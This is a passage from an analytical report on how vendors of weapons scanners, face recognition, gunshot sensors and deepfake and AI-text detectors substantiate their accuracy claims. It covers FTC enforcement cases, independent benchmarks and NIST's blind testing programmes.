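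The longer, private version contained the results a school would most want to see. According to IPVM, the scanner caught 92 percent of micro-compact pistols and 53 percent of knives, and some types of knife got through every time. The evaluators recommended "full-transparency to potential customers" about the knife results. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* gives the knife figure as 58 percent, which fits the BBC's report that the scanner missed 42 percent of large knives in 24 walk-throughs. With ten misses in 24 attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 63 percent, so the small size of the test matters more than the difference between the reported figures.

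The public report obscured the knife score of 1.3 mainly by averaging it with the scores for seven other categories of metal weapons, which produced a combined score of 2.7. The headline score then gave this combined score the same weight as items such as whether the tablet showed a red icon when it lost its connection, for which Express got full marks. The exercise also left out laptops, umbrellas and other large harmless objects, which are common causes of false alarms in schools. An Evolv vice-president changed "will" to "may" in the original draft's warning that these objects will produce false alerts.

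Evolv and NCS4 both dispute IPVM's account. Evolv's marketing chief said that the company never asked for changes to the scores, but IPVM has an email in which she asks whether NCS4 could delete one (NCS4 kept it). She also said that publishing the details would give attackers a blueprint. NCS4 said that it controlled the master document, that Evolv's tracked changes were only feedback, and that evaluators approved any changes to their comments. It also said that its exercise reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities", which seems to conflict with how Evolv was advertising this report.

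The security argument has some merit, because a public list of knives the scanners miss would help a student plan an attack. Evolv instead offered the private report to customers and prospects who signed a confidentiality agreement. This only helps buyers who know to ask for it, and WCNC reported that the school district in Columbus, where the test took place, had not received the report before buying its scanners.

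In February 2024 Evolv announced that a UK government security agency was among the testers that had found Express highly effective. The agency does not do that kind of testing, and Evolv changed the wording after the BBC asked about it. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Evolv then said a private company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the system. Metrix replied that it had run tests but that it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", because judging the results was outside its remit.

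The second count of the FTC's complaint concerned the NCS4 report. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv did not disclose that it had helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored luncheons at the centre's conferences.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and told NBC Chicago that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products, only past marketing. That description is generous, because the FTC alleged, according to Ferguson's summary, that Express failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings.

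The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), took effect in December 2024 and let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023 without paying for the remaining years. It excluded districts that had bought 15 or more units, had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, or had added more units over 45 days after their first deployment. The reason was presumably that these buyers knew what they were getting, though a month of ordinary use shows a school how often laptops set off the alarm and almost nothing about missed knives. If Utica, the district at the centre of the case, signed its contract in the month its board bought the system, it missed the cancellation window by a few weeks at most.

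### IntelliVision: a claim that public results contradicted

IntelliVision, a California company, sold face recognition software to manufacturers and installers, and its parent company built the software into home security panels. From late 2018 IntelliVision's website advertised "zero gender or racial bias", and the company told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market. It also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces.

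In this case the FTC could check the claims against results already on a government website. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision notes that in December 2023 they were not among the 100 best for false non-match rate, which is how often software fails to match two pictures of the same person. Error rates also differed by sex and region of birth. The "millions of faces" were pictures of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those pictures. Such copies can make software more robust to changes in lighting or angle, but they add no new people, and whether software works equally well for everyone depends on the variety of people in its training data.

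"Zero bias" is harder to judge than "top accuracy" because people disagree about what bias means. Ferguson (2024), in another *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to pick a definition. He wrote that it could depend on whether error rates are equal across groups, or on the developer's intentions or diligence. But IntelliVision used the word without defining it, so it had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

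The same reasoning could apply to much more than claims about bias. A school principal who reads "98 percent accurate" might reasonably take it to mean that 98 percent of flagged essays are machine-written. A vendor that does not say which measure it is using would then also need evidence for that figure, the positive predictive value, at a base rate realistic for schools. The FTC has not yet used this theory against a detector vendor in any of these three matters, though Ferguson's argument seems to support doing so.

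### What "competent and reliable" requires

All three cases rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC treats an objective claim about performance as deceptive if the vendor lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, even if the claim later proves true.

The Workado and Evolv orders define "competent and reliable evidence" in the same words, as tests, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated it objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as giving accurate results. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality and quantity. For Workado the FTC added "timeliness", which is useful because the text its product must detect changes with every new chatbot. A test from 2023 might have supported a claim then but be worthless for the same claim now,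 and the order applies each time Workado repeats a claim.

The main weakness of this standard for buyers is that the FTC usually enforces it after they have paid. IntelliVision made its bias claims for about five years, and the FTC's complaint came after the claims had stopped. Workado's final order came in August 2025, a year after the company had stopped selling the paid subscription. Each order also binds only the company named in it, so a competitor with an equally poor test can carry on until the FTC acts against it.

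The standard also covers only what vendors claim about their products. Workado may keep selling a detector that misses nearly half of AI-written text as long as it doesn't claim better accuracy. The notice the FTC drafted for Workado's customers even includes the hope that they will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing".

The FTC's order also doesn't require anyone outside Workado to run the test. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The agency refused, saying that substantiating evidence "may include independent testing" but that the order was sufficient without it. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a provision requiring Workado to post a statement of its evidence on any web page where it makes accuracy claims. The final order contains no such provision, although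 one of its definitions still refers to it. Workado therefore has to keep its evidence for the regulator but doesn't have to show it to customers.

It is also unclear what methods "the profession" accepts for testing a detector, whereas drugs and coffee pots have established tests. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring tells its clients that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing but will probably require information about how the vendor trained and tested the model.

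The initial penalties are light. Workado paid nothing, though each later violation of the order can cost it up to $53,088. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC cannot recover customers' money under the part of the law it later used against Evolv. Even the cancellation right was controversial within the agency. Ferguson thought it was at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, thought it exceeded that authority because it rewrote contracts that gave schools no right to cancel. Neither commissioner thought the FTC could get the schools a refund in this case.

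### ShotSpotter and the meaning of an error

ShotSpotter's parent company, now called SoundThinking, hired someone to check its claim that its gunshot sensors are 97 percent accurate, in order to respond to doubts about the figure. Software picks out possible gunfire, then the company's staff listen to the recording and either alert the police or dismiss the sound, usually within a minute.

Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, which SoundThinking commissioned, explains where the 97 percent comes from. Police departments report possible errors to SoundThinking, which investigates each report, decides whether there was an error, and records the errors it accepts. Edgeworth reviewed the underlying data and analyses for 2019 to 2021 and arrived at 97.69 percent.

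An alert therefore seems to count as correct unless a police department reports it as an error and the company agrees. But officers who find an empty street have little to report, and a department can't report a missed gunshot unless it learns of the shot from an emergency call or a wounded person.

The company also quotes a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. Such a rate usually means false alarms as a share of all the harmless bangs the sensors picked up, including those the staff dismissed. But the company describes the 0.5 percent as part of its 97 percent figure, so it has probably divided false alarms by the gunfire incidents in its records instead.

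Critics have instead measured how often police find evidence of a shooting. In Chicago, the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, found in 2021 that 89 percent of alerts led police to no gun-related crime and 86 percent led to no report of any crime, according to a University of Michigan briefing (2026). The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (June 2024) found that officers could not confirm a shooting for between 80 and 92 percent of alerts in eight sample months in 2022 and 2023, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

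These figures can all be right at once. Suppose police respond to 100 alerts. They find shell casings, a victim or a witness at 12 locations and nothing at 87. The last alert turns out to be fireworks, and they report it as an error. The system is 99 percent accurate if only reported errors count against it, yet 88 percent of its alerts are unconfirmed. Based on these counts, the share of alerts that were really gunfire could be anywhere from 12 to 99 percent.

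On ShotSpotter's website, SoundThinking calls the charge of a high false positive rate "absolutely false" and says that the 97 percent figure comes directly from police reports and has been independently confirmed. The company has also called the New York audit "misinformed", and its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) denies both that Edgeworth's audit is unreliable and that the company has no contractual liability for false alerts. In fairness to the company, a critic who treats every unconfirmed alert as false is making the opposite mistake to the company's.

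Some police departments report errors much more diligently than others. Edgeworth considered whether this distorts the result and found that the accuracy rate did not seem to depend on it. That finding does not address errors that even a diligent department cannot recognise, because those are missing from every department's reports. An audit of the company's records can confirm that it counted the reports correctly, but it cannot identify errors that officers never knew about.

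Police could get better evidence by firing blanks and setting off fireworks at times and places that the company's reviewers don't know about, then comparing the alerts with a list of what they set off. This would be expensive and would disturb residents, and blanks may not sound exactly like live rounds. Still, even a few dozen trials would be useful because police would know what made each sound, which neither side knows for every sound in its current figures.

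### The case for letting vendors test

Vendors' own testing is still useful because they have far more data than anyone else, including failures that customers report in confidence and police videos that no outside laboratory could obtain. A vendor with a good test set can also rerun it overnight before each update. Outside researchers' benchmarks take months to prepare and publish, and by then the vendor may have replaced the version they tested.

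The Workado case is some evidence in favour of developers testing their own work. The Norwegian students who built the model also tested it, and they published the figures that later discredited Workado's claim. They had much less reason than Workado to hide a bad result. The problem began when Workado, which had a product to sell, chose which of their figures to use.

Vendors can reduce that temptation by committing to publish in scientific journals, where reviewers can ask about missing results. In October 2026, Magnet Forensics, which sells software to digital investigators, announced a programme of this kind, an AI Research Lab that it says will give investigators and courts "evidence – not claims" about AI tools (Magnet Forensics, 2026). The lab's first study, in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, tested an automated expert system in the company's own product, Magnet Verify. Twenty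 trained examiners judged whether each of 14 video files was authentic, and the researchers compared the examiners' opinions and the system's conclusions with the known answers. The files included camera originals, edited videos, social media clips, AI-generated videos and some designed to be difficult.

Magnet presents the study as its own lab's work, so this is a vendor testing its own product, whatever the individual authors' affiliations. It is much better evidence than a bare percentage in a brochure, because the design is public and the product is compared with people who do the job. But examiners and software were both interpreting authentication data about the files, so the study mainly tests which of them draws better conclusions from such data. It is weaker evidence on whether an agency's hardest cases leave any usable traces in that data.

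The number of files is a bigger problem. Twenty examiners are a decent sample, but their 280 opinions cover only 14 files. Even if the software got every file right, its true error rate on similar files could be as high as 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If three of the files were AI-generated and it got all three right, its error rate on AI-generated files could still be as high as 63 percent. Peer reviewers can point this out and ask for more cautious conclusions. But they normally see only the manuscript, so they would struggle to notice if someone had picked files that happened to suit the software.

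## What outside researchers found when they tested detectors

Researchers with no detector to sell have tested dozens of deepfake detectors, including many commercial ones. Detectors usually score lower in these tests than in their developers' own, and paid products usually beat free ones. A vendor that ranks first in one test can rank last among the same competitors in another. Most of the tests are small and several use deliberately difficult files, so they are more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting how often a detector will be wrong in a particular newsroom or police station.

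### Fakes that people really posted

For years, developers mostly tested their detectors on fakes made in laboratories. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) built a test set, Deepfake-Eval-2024, from video, audio and images that circulated online in 2024. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images on this set than on older ones.

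The reported drop by half is in AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so a detector that starts near 1 and loses half has lost nearly all its ability to distinguish fakes. The figures apply only to free models used as downloaded, though people sometimes quote them as if all detectors lost half their accuracy in the real world. Commercial products did better, but Deshmukh and colleagues note that they were still much less accurate than vendors advertise. These results are now mainly of historical interest because both the fakes and the detectors date from 2024 or earlier.

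Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, ran a similar test at Purdue University on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents. Most of the files were fairly low resolution, as social media files tend to be. The test covered 15 detectors from universities and a US military research programme. The best university detectors reached an AUC of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos, while the best government ones reached 0.57 and 0.66. One government detector missed over 99 percent of the fake images and every fake video. The test was partly unfair to that detector because its developers had built it for an older family of image generators, but someone with a suspicious picture doesn't know which generator made it.

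The commercial tools, which the researchers tested in September 2025, varied much more:

| Tool | Files | Accuracy | AUC | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | images | 93.5% | 0.96 | 5.5% |
| Incode | images | 91.1% | 0.53 | 2.6% |
| Is It AI | images | 89.6% | 0.96 | 12.0% |
| AI or Not | images | 89.2% | 0.95 | 12.0% |
| Hive | images | 83.6% | 0.94 | 18.5% |
| Winston | images | 61.6% | 0.86 | 43.5% |
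| BrandWell | images | 59.0% | 0.39 | 31.6% |
| Deepfake Detector | images | 49.6% | 0.69 | 58.5% |
| Illuminarty | images | 49.4% | 0.70 | 57.1% |
| Incode | videos | 77.3% | 0.45 | 10.5% |
| AI or Not | videos | 75.1% | 0.59 | 17.0% |
| Hive | videos | 44.5% | 0.78 | 66.0% |

According to Lin and colleagues, several of the companies claim more than 98 or 99 percent accuracy, yet four of the tools scored below 65 percent on images. Labeling every item "fake" would have scored about 86 percent on the images and 82 percent on the videos. Only four tools beat that on images, and none did on videos.

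Incode's second place on images is less reliable than it appears, because the tool rejects pictures without a large enough face and its percentages are consistent with a total of only about 56 images. BrandWell also rejected some files.

The number of genuine images in the test is uncertain. Lin and colleagues list 214 fake and 18 genuine images. But a free AI model that called every image fake was right 86.2 percent of the time, which fits a split of 200 fake and 32 genuine images. The other error rates also fit that split. If that split is correct, Reality Defender wrongly flagged four genuine images, and Hive and AI or Not flagged one each.

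Lin and colleagues also misread Hive's 66 percent on videos, which measures fakes that the tool accepted as real, as a strong tendency to call real videos fake. By the same arithmetic, Hive wrongly flagged only about three of 32 genuine videos, so a platform worried about removing real videos would draw the opposite conclusion.

What counts as "fake" is also debatable. The instructions for labelling the files generally counted memes, cartoons and ordinary Photoshop edits as fake, so a tool that correctly finds no AI-generated content in a Photoshopped picture is scored as wrong. This is reasonable if the aim is to tell readers whether to trust a picture, but less fair to a vendor that only offered to detect AI generation.

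General-purpose chatbots did surprisingly well at separating real from fake. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.97 on images and 0.85 on videos, higher than any of the commercial detectors. Lin and colleagues suggest that searching online may help such models. That would help a journalist checking a famous picture, but not a school checking a video that nobody outside the school has seen.

### Good scores, badly placed thresholds

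Deshmukh and colleagues chose the 100 images in VendorBench-100 to be hard for detectors. Some are genuine selfies with only the face swapped, and others are real photographs in which a phone's AI editor changed one small area. Seventy-eight are also small, at no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. The researchers ranked 36 detectors by Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), on which guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1.

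| Type | Number tested | Median MCC | Best MCC | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial detectors | 5 | 0.32 | 0.88 (Neural Defend) | 0.90 |
| General-purpose AI models | 7 | 0.20 | 0.39 (Gemini) | 0.63 |
| Open-source detectors | 24 | 0.06 | 0.29 (ntire2026_deepfake) | 0.57 |

Commercial detectors scored higher as a group, mostly because of Neural Defend (0.88) and Reality Defender (0.65), which were far ahead of everything else. The other three commercial detectors scored between 0.26 and 0.32, below Gemini, which Google did not design for the task.

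Some of the low scorers usually ranked fakes above genuine images but still missed most of the fakes. TruthScan and Hive, the two products mentioned earlier, had high AUCs but caught only about a third of the fakes, and neither flagged any genuine images. DRCT, a free detector from academic research, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.79, and each caught 35 percent of the fakes. All four could probably have caught many more at a lower threshold.

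Deshmukh and colleagues blame this on the products' "shipped" threshold, which is a little unfair. They applied a cut-off of 0.5 to every detector's score themselves, and a vendor may advise its customers to use a different one. Their test shows what happens when a customer treats anything scored above 50 percent as fake, as many people without training probably would.

Even the winner's false positive rate is very uncertain. Neural Defend flagged three of the 21 genuine images, so its true rate on similar images could plausibly be from about 3 to 36 percent. A newsroom could perhaps tolerate 3 percent, but at 36 percent its staff would soon start ignoring the flags. The test also included only a few images from many of the generators, so it cannot show which generators a product handles badly.

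A threshold that works in one test can fail badly in another. Community Forensics, a free image detector, was trained on pictures from 4,803 generators, and its developers reported 89.2 percent accuracy. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, reports that Ren, Zhou and colleagues later measured 75 percent (or 78, according to one of their tables). The two groups used different images, so the drop does not mean that the developers misreported anything.

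Ali then ran a version of the detector on 2,000 images that people had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 genuine photographs. It was 53.7 percent accurate. It caught only 7.5 percent of the fakes and flagged one genuine photograph. Most of the fakes scored higher than the genuine photographs, but far below the threshold.

No single threshold would have suited the downloadable model on both sets of images. A lower one would have helped on the set where the model missed far too many fakes. But when Deshmukh and colleagues tested the same model, it flagged 38 percent of the genuine images while catching 53 percent of the fakes, and a lower threshold would have made those false alarms even more common.

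In Ali's test, the genuine photographs came from Flickr uploads between 2004 and early 2014, while the fakes came from posts on X in April 2026. The two groups therefore also differ in age, size and compression. This weakens the test, because a detector might respond to any of these differences rather than to authenticity.

On a smaller set of 400 images, Ali also tried combining four detectors with a check for OpenAI's invisible watermark. Treating an image as fake if any of the five methods flagged it caught 98 percent of the fakes, but also flagged 28 percent of the genuine photographs. Requiring two methods to agree reduced false alarms to 2 percent and still caught 91.5 percent of the fakes. This is encouraging for buyers who can afford more than one detector, but Ali acknowledges that a single detector with a stricter threshold also reduces false alarms while missing more fakes, and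 did not compare the two approaches.

### An investigator against free tools

*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared six free tools with an investigator who had analysed images for law enforcement. The investigator sorted 150 images by eye, using only zoom, and got 94 percent right. On the same images, the automatic classifiers FaceOnLive, Bitmind and DecopyAI got 79, 68 and 66 percent right.

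All three classifiers correctly identified at least 92 percent of the genuine images, but they missed between 30 and 52 percent of the fakes. None caught any of the ten fakes made with HeyGen, a commercial service that produces talking avatars. With only ten images, a classifier that catches a quarter of HeyGen fakes would still miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. But the fact that all three classifiers missed all ten suggests a real weakness in detecting HeyGen fakes.

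The other three tools, FotoForensics, Forensically and InVID & WeVerify, produce maps of compression and noise that a person has to interpret, rather than a verdict. Using these maps on a separate set of 100 images, the investigators reached accuracies of 69 to 78 percent. They caught most of the fakes, but with InVID & WeVerify they also judged 62 percent of the genuine photographs to be fake. Harmless features such as recompression or strong colour contrast can look suspicious on the maps.

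Rettinger and colleagues found that one experienced investigator beat three free classifiers on 150 images. This is narrower than their conclusion that human evaluators substantially outperform all the tools. Many of the fakes also came from older generators such as StyleGAN3 and Midjourney 6. The investigator relied heavily on badly drawn eyes, teeth and objects, which newer generators produce less often.

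The comparison with the three mapping tools isn't valid, because the images were different and an investigator made the final decision in both cases. The tools may even have made the investigators less accurate. They got 94 percent right by eye on one set and at most 78 percent with the maps on the other, though the second set may just have been harder. Having the same people judge the same images with and without the tools would show whether the tools help, and it would cost little.

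When the study's investigator and a classifier gave the same answer, they were right 97 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the investigator was right in 83 to 89 percent of cases, usually because the classifier had missed a fake. A police force with a good examiner would therefore lose a lot of accuracy if it let one of these classifiers overrule the examiner.

### Do the standard test sets measure forensic skill?

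Low scores on new material raise the question of what detectors learned from the old material. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* with a deliberately simple detector. They took AI models trained to represent ordinary video, images or speech, but not to spot fakes, and left them unchanged. They ran each test file through these models and recorded the numbers from one layer. Then they fitted one of the simplest possible classifiers, a weighted sum of those numbers, to separate real from fake.

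| Test set | Simple classifier | Best specialist detector |
|---|---|---|
| AIGVDBench (video) | AUC 0.885 | AUC 0.898 |
| Celeb-DF++ (faces) | AUC 0.797 | AUC 0.830 |
| ASVspoof 2019 (speech) | 4.8% equal error rate | 4.0% equal error rate |

(The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common, so lower is better.)

The simple classifier nearly matched the best specialist detectors and beat most of the others. Pagon and colleagues therefore argue that high scores on these test sets mostly reflect a general understanding of video, images or speech. If they are right, a high score is weak evidence that a specialist detector has learned anything about forgery.

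I think this goes a little too far, because general knowledge can be forensic knowledge.

A bank teller who has handled thousands of genuine notes may notice a forged one without having studied forgeries, and that would not make the forgery a bad test. The simple classifier also had an advantage, because Pagon and colleagues seem to have picked the best layer after seeing the test results. The choice of layer made a large difference on Celeb-DF++, where the AUC was 0.80 at layer 6 and 0.48 at layer 11.

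The variation between generators is more convincing evidence of a problem. For the video test, the simple classifier was trained on fakes from only one generator, Open-Sora. It separated some other generators' videos from real ones almost perfectly, but its AUC was only 0.63 for Wan and 0.66 for Pika. The classifier tended to do better on generators whose videos were closer to the training fakes than to real footage in the model's internal representations.

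A test set with 31 generators may include many that are nearly interchangeable for testing a detector. A detector can have a high average score on those and still fail on the few generators a careful forger would choose. Buyers can guard against this by asking for separate results for each generator.

### How quickly a ranking ages

Podonos, a company that evaluates AI voices, ranks audio deepfake detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half of them real and half synthetic, and keeps the right answers secret. It explains in Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* that vendors all advertise figures around 99 percent, each from a test set that the vendor controls. Podonos published five rankings between May and October 2026:

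| Release | Systems | Leader | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 8 | Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 98.05% |
| 23 June | 16 | Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 98.05% |
| 14 August | 18 | Resemble DETECT-World | 99.47% |
| 27 September | 23 | deetech.ai | 99.56% |
| 29 October | 28 | Neural Defend ARCAS | 99.93% |

*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) is the source for this history, and all three writers work for the company that won in October. Podonos's own posts confirm that Resemble AI led in May and June and that deetech.ai and Neural Defend later took first place. The top-ranked product changed three times, and two of those changes put a different company in first place.

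DETECT-3B Omni fell from first place to ninth in under six months, even though its score on the same clips did not change. The product a buyer chose in May was no worse in October, but a brochure that still called it the leading detector would have been out of date.

General conclusions go out of date just as quickly. In June, Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* reported that all nine open-source detectors scored between 47.6 and 62.9 percent, including those trained on newer data. Earlier academic results were similar. In *VoiceWukong*, the best of 12 detectors had an equal error rate of 13.5 percent, and the rest exceeded 20 percent. But by the August release, an open model had scored above 95 percent.

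The rising scores may overstate how much detectors have improved. Podonos ran only three of the 18 commercial entries itself. For the rest, vendors ran their own detectors on the public clips and emailed the answers to Podonos. This procedure does not verify that the answers came from the product on sale. The genuine clips also come from three public speech collections, so a vendor could identify many of them by searching for the originals, even though the answers are secret. There is no sign that any vendor has done this.

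Vendors also see their results before deciding whether to publish them, which lets them hide bad ones. Since October, Podonos has limited each vendor to one submission a month. This makes it harder to improve a score by trial and error, but vendors can still withhold bad results.

Neural Defend made three mistakes, against 20 for deetech.ai. That lead is too large to be luck, if Neural Defend's answers are taken at face value. But the clips are clean recordings, and many buyers are banks and call centres that need to check telephone calls. Podonos has released versions of the clips that imitate phone lines, but Selvarajan and colleagues report that no results on them were public yet.

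### The same vendors in different tests

Several of these tests included Hive and Reality Defender, so readers can see how much a result depends on the files. The counts for the political files are based on an assumed 32 genuine images and 32 genuine videos.

| Test | Vendor | Fakes missed | Genuine files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political images | Hive | 18.5% | 1 of 32 |
| Political images | Reality Defender | 5.5% | 4 of 32 |
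| Political videos | Hive | 66% | 3 of 32 |
| VendorBench-100 images | Hive | 70% | 0 of 21 |
| VendorBench-100 images | Reality Defender | 16% | 2 of 21 |
| GPT-Image-2 images | Hive | 16% | 0 of 200 |
| Podonos voice clips | Hive | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Podonos voice clips | Reality Defender | 3.6% | 53.7% |

Hive's detector missed 16 to 70 percent of the fakes but seldom flagged genuine files. On images and voices, a flag was therefore fairly good evidence of a fake, but a clean result was often weak evidence that a file was genuine. The detector's best result may be partly due to updates. When it caught a GPT-Image-2 picture, it usually identified that generator, so Hive had probably already trained it on such pictures. Ali also lists two earlier tests, one of them a University of Chicago study of artworks, in which Hive scored 98 and 100 percent.

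Reality Defender had the highest accuracy of the commercial tools on political images and the lowest on voices. The voice figures leave out the 17 percent of clips it rejected, including all those shorter than 1.5 seconds. A bank that chose its voice detector because of the image results would have bought a product that, in Podonos's test, wrongly flagged more than half of the genuine speech it accepted.

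## How government-run blind tests work

A government laboratory can remove many of the weaknesses of vendors' tests by running the software itself, on files the vendor has never seen. NIST has done this continuously for face recognition since 2017, in what it now calls the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. The process has five steps:

1. The developer packages its algorithm as a compiled program that works with a published NIST interface. It does not have to hand over its source code.
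2. The developer runs the program on a small practice set and sends NIST the output along with the software. NIST repeats the run to check that its copy behaves in the same way.
3. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using large collections of photographs from sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police arrests. The developer never receives these pictures.
4. NIST compares the algorithms at matching false positive rates. In the simplest test, it sets each threshold so that every algorithm wrongly matches different people equally often, then counts how often each one fails to match two pictures of the same person.
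5. NIST publishes the results under the developer's name and adds new ones as developers submit new versions.

The fourth step stops a vendor from quoting its catch rate at one setting and its false alarm rate at another. It also keeps a good algorithm from scoring poorly because of a badly chosen factory threshold, which happened to some of the image detectors in VendorBench-100. The buyer still has to find a suitable threshold for the product it installs.

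These tests have given face recognition buyers information that vendors would not have. NIST reported in 2018 that the best algorithms failed to find a person who was in the database in about 0.2 percent of searches, down from 4 percent in 2014. A police force with a four-year-old system could see that it was probably well out of date. In 2019, NIST researchers Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka published a comparison of how 189 algorithms performed across demographic groups. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others, but some algorithms had much smaller gaps, so buyers could choose one of those. Regulators can also use the public results, as the FTC did in its case against IntelliVision.

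Entry is voluntary, so a vendor with a poor product can stay out, and buyers can't tell whether that is why it didn't enter. The developer also chooses what to submit. It might submit a slow research prototype but sell a faster product, or sell an update that NIST has never tested. A buyer can ask which NIST entry corresponds to the product on offer, but usually can't verify the answer. A good result on visa photographs is also weak evidence of how well a product will work on dim footage from a shop's ceiling camera.

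Federal regulations state that NIST "does not approve, recommend, or endorse any proprietary product". A vendor can truthfully say that NIST tested its algorithm, but not that NIST approved it.

Nothing comparable exists yet for deepfake detectors. NIST's *PREP0003810 Job Description* (2026), an advertisement for a researcher to work on deepfakes in live video, says there are "no well-established metrics, tests, or standards" for measuring how well products detect them in practice. It says NIST would ideally build a programme modelled on the one for face recognition.

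### The 2024 test of AI-text detectors

NIST's GenAI programme, which tests both generators and detectors of AI content, began in 2024 with a pilot on written text. Generator teams wrote software to summarise sets of about 25 news articles in up to 250 words, and detector teams tried to tell those summaries from ones written by people. Each round's AI summaries were used in the next round's test, so both sides could adapt. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, report that 172 organisations and individuals registered, but only 11 detector teams and six generator teams took part.

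| Round | Detector teams | Their entries | AI summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 50 | 64 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 137 | 430 | 100 |
| 3 | 6 | 160 | 1,503 | 180 |

This blind test was weaker than the one for face recognition. The detector teams downloaded the summaries, ran their own software and uploaded a score for each text. They did not have the answers, but NIST could not check that the scores came from a product or even from software. The published results identify teams only by codes such as 18126.

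In the first round, the AI summaries all came from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the entries' AUCs ranged from about 0.4, slightly worse than guessing, to 1. Team 6655b's results varied too much for one score to describe the team. In that round it had both the best entry and one of the worst. The best had an AUC of 0.996 against GPT-3.5 and separated GPT-4's summaries from human ones perfectly. The other gave nearly every text a score of zero and had an AUC of 0.48 against GPT-3.5. In the third round, several of the team's entries had an AUC of only 0.31 against two sets of AI summaries.

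One third-round entry, from team 18126, shows how much a detector's accuracy can depend on the generator. Its AUC was 0.997 against some sets of AI summaries and 0.497 against others. The published scores are consistent with a detector that scored nearly every text 0 or 1, wrongly flagged one of the 180 human summaries, caught every summary in at least seven AI sets, and missed every summary in at least four others. One generator team produced all seven of the sets it caught and two of the four it missed. A detector like this would catch every student who used one program but might miss every student who used an earlier version of it.

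Some detectors were much more consistent. Team b3cd9 submitted one entry in each round. Its third-round entry had well-calibrated scores and an AUC of at least 0.996 against 26 of the 50 sets of AI summaries.

Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors generally improved from round to round, because a larger share of entries had AUCs close to 1. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The test sets changed, and five of the 11 teams dropped out. If weaker teams were more likely to leave, the average would have risen even if no detector improved. The comparison also counts entries rather than teams, and team 18126 alone made 92 of the 160 entries in the last round.

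The pilot also left out the cases that schools probably find hardest, such as essays that a student drafted and a chatbot polished. Every text was written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, and all were short summaries of news stories, which few teachers set as homework.

### How Pindrop advertised its result

Team 18126 was Pindrop, a company best known for software that checks callers' voices for banks and call centres. On its web page about the pilot, Pindrop identifies itself by this code, describes its performance as "exceptional" and says the results mean "Our industry-deployed solution is extremely accurate at detecting deepfakes."

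Pindrop deserves some credit for giving its team code, which lets anyone look up its entries in NIST's report. Those entries include the one that missed every summary in four sets. NIST also lists 27 of the pilot's worst failures in the third round. In each, a detector did no better than guessing on a set of AI summaries and scored them as almost certainly human-written. Nine of the 27 came from Pindrop's entries.

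Pindrop made 147 entries across the three rounds, 42 percent of all entries from outside teams. This wasn't improper, since research pilots are meant for trying out different versions. But Pindrop's advertising doesn't mention how many entries it made, and readers need that number to interpret a good score. The best of 92 attempts on the same texts will look better than a typical one, partly by luck. NIST's website also returned a score report after each upload, so a team could learn which changes raised its score on those particular texts.

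"Deepfakes" is also a broad word for the news summaries NIST used in its test. Much of Pindrop's page is clearly about text, but the sentence about its "industry-deployed solution" does not make that clear. A bank that buys Pindrop's software to detect cloned voices could not judge how well it does so from a test on news summaries.

When an official test reports results under codes instead of names, teams with good results can identify themselves and the others can stay anonymous. Buyers who hear about the test only from vendors that scored well will overestimate how good the field is.

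### The 2026 challenges

NIST's rules for its next text challenge would fix several of these problems. Under the evaluation plan updated in February (NIST, 2026), detector teams submit their software in a sealed package, and NIST runs it on its own servers with texts the teams never see. NIST limits the number of entries and will report results by team name. Participants "may not make advertising claims about their standing in the evaluation".

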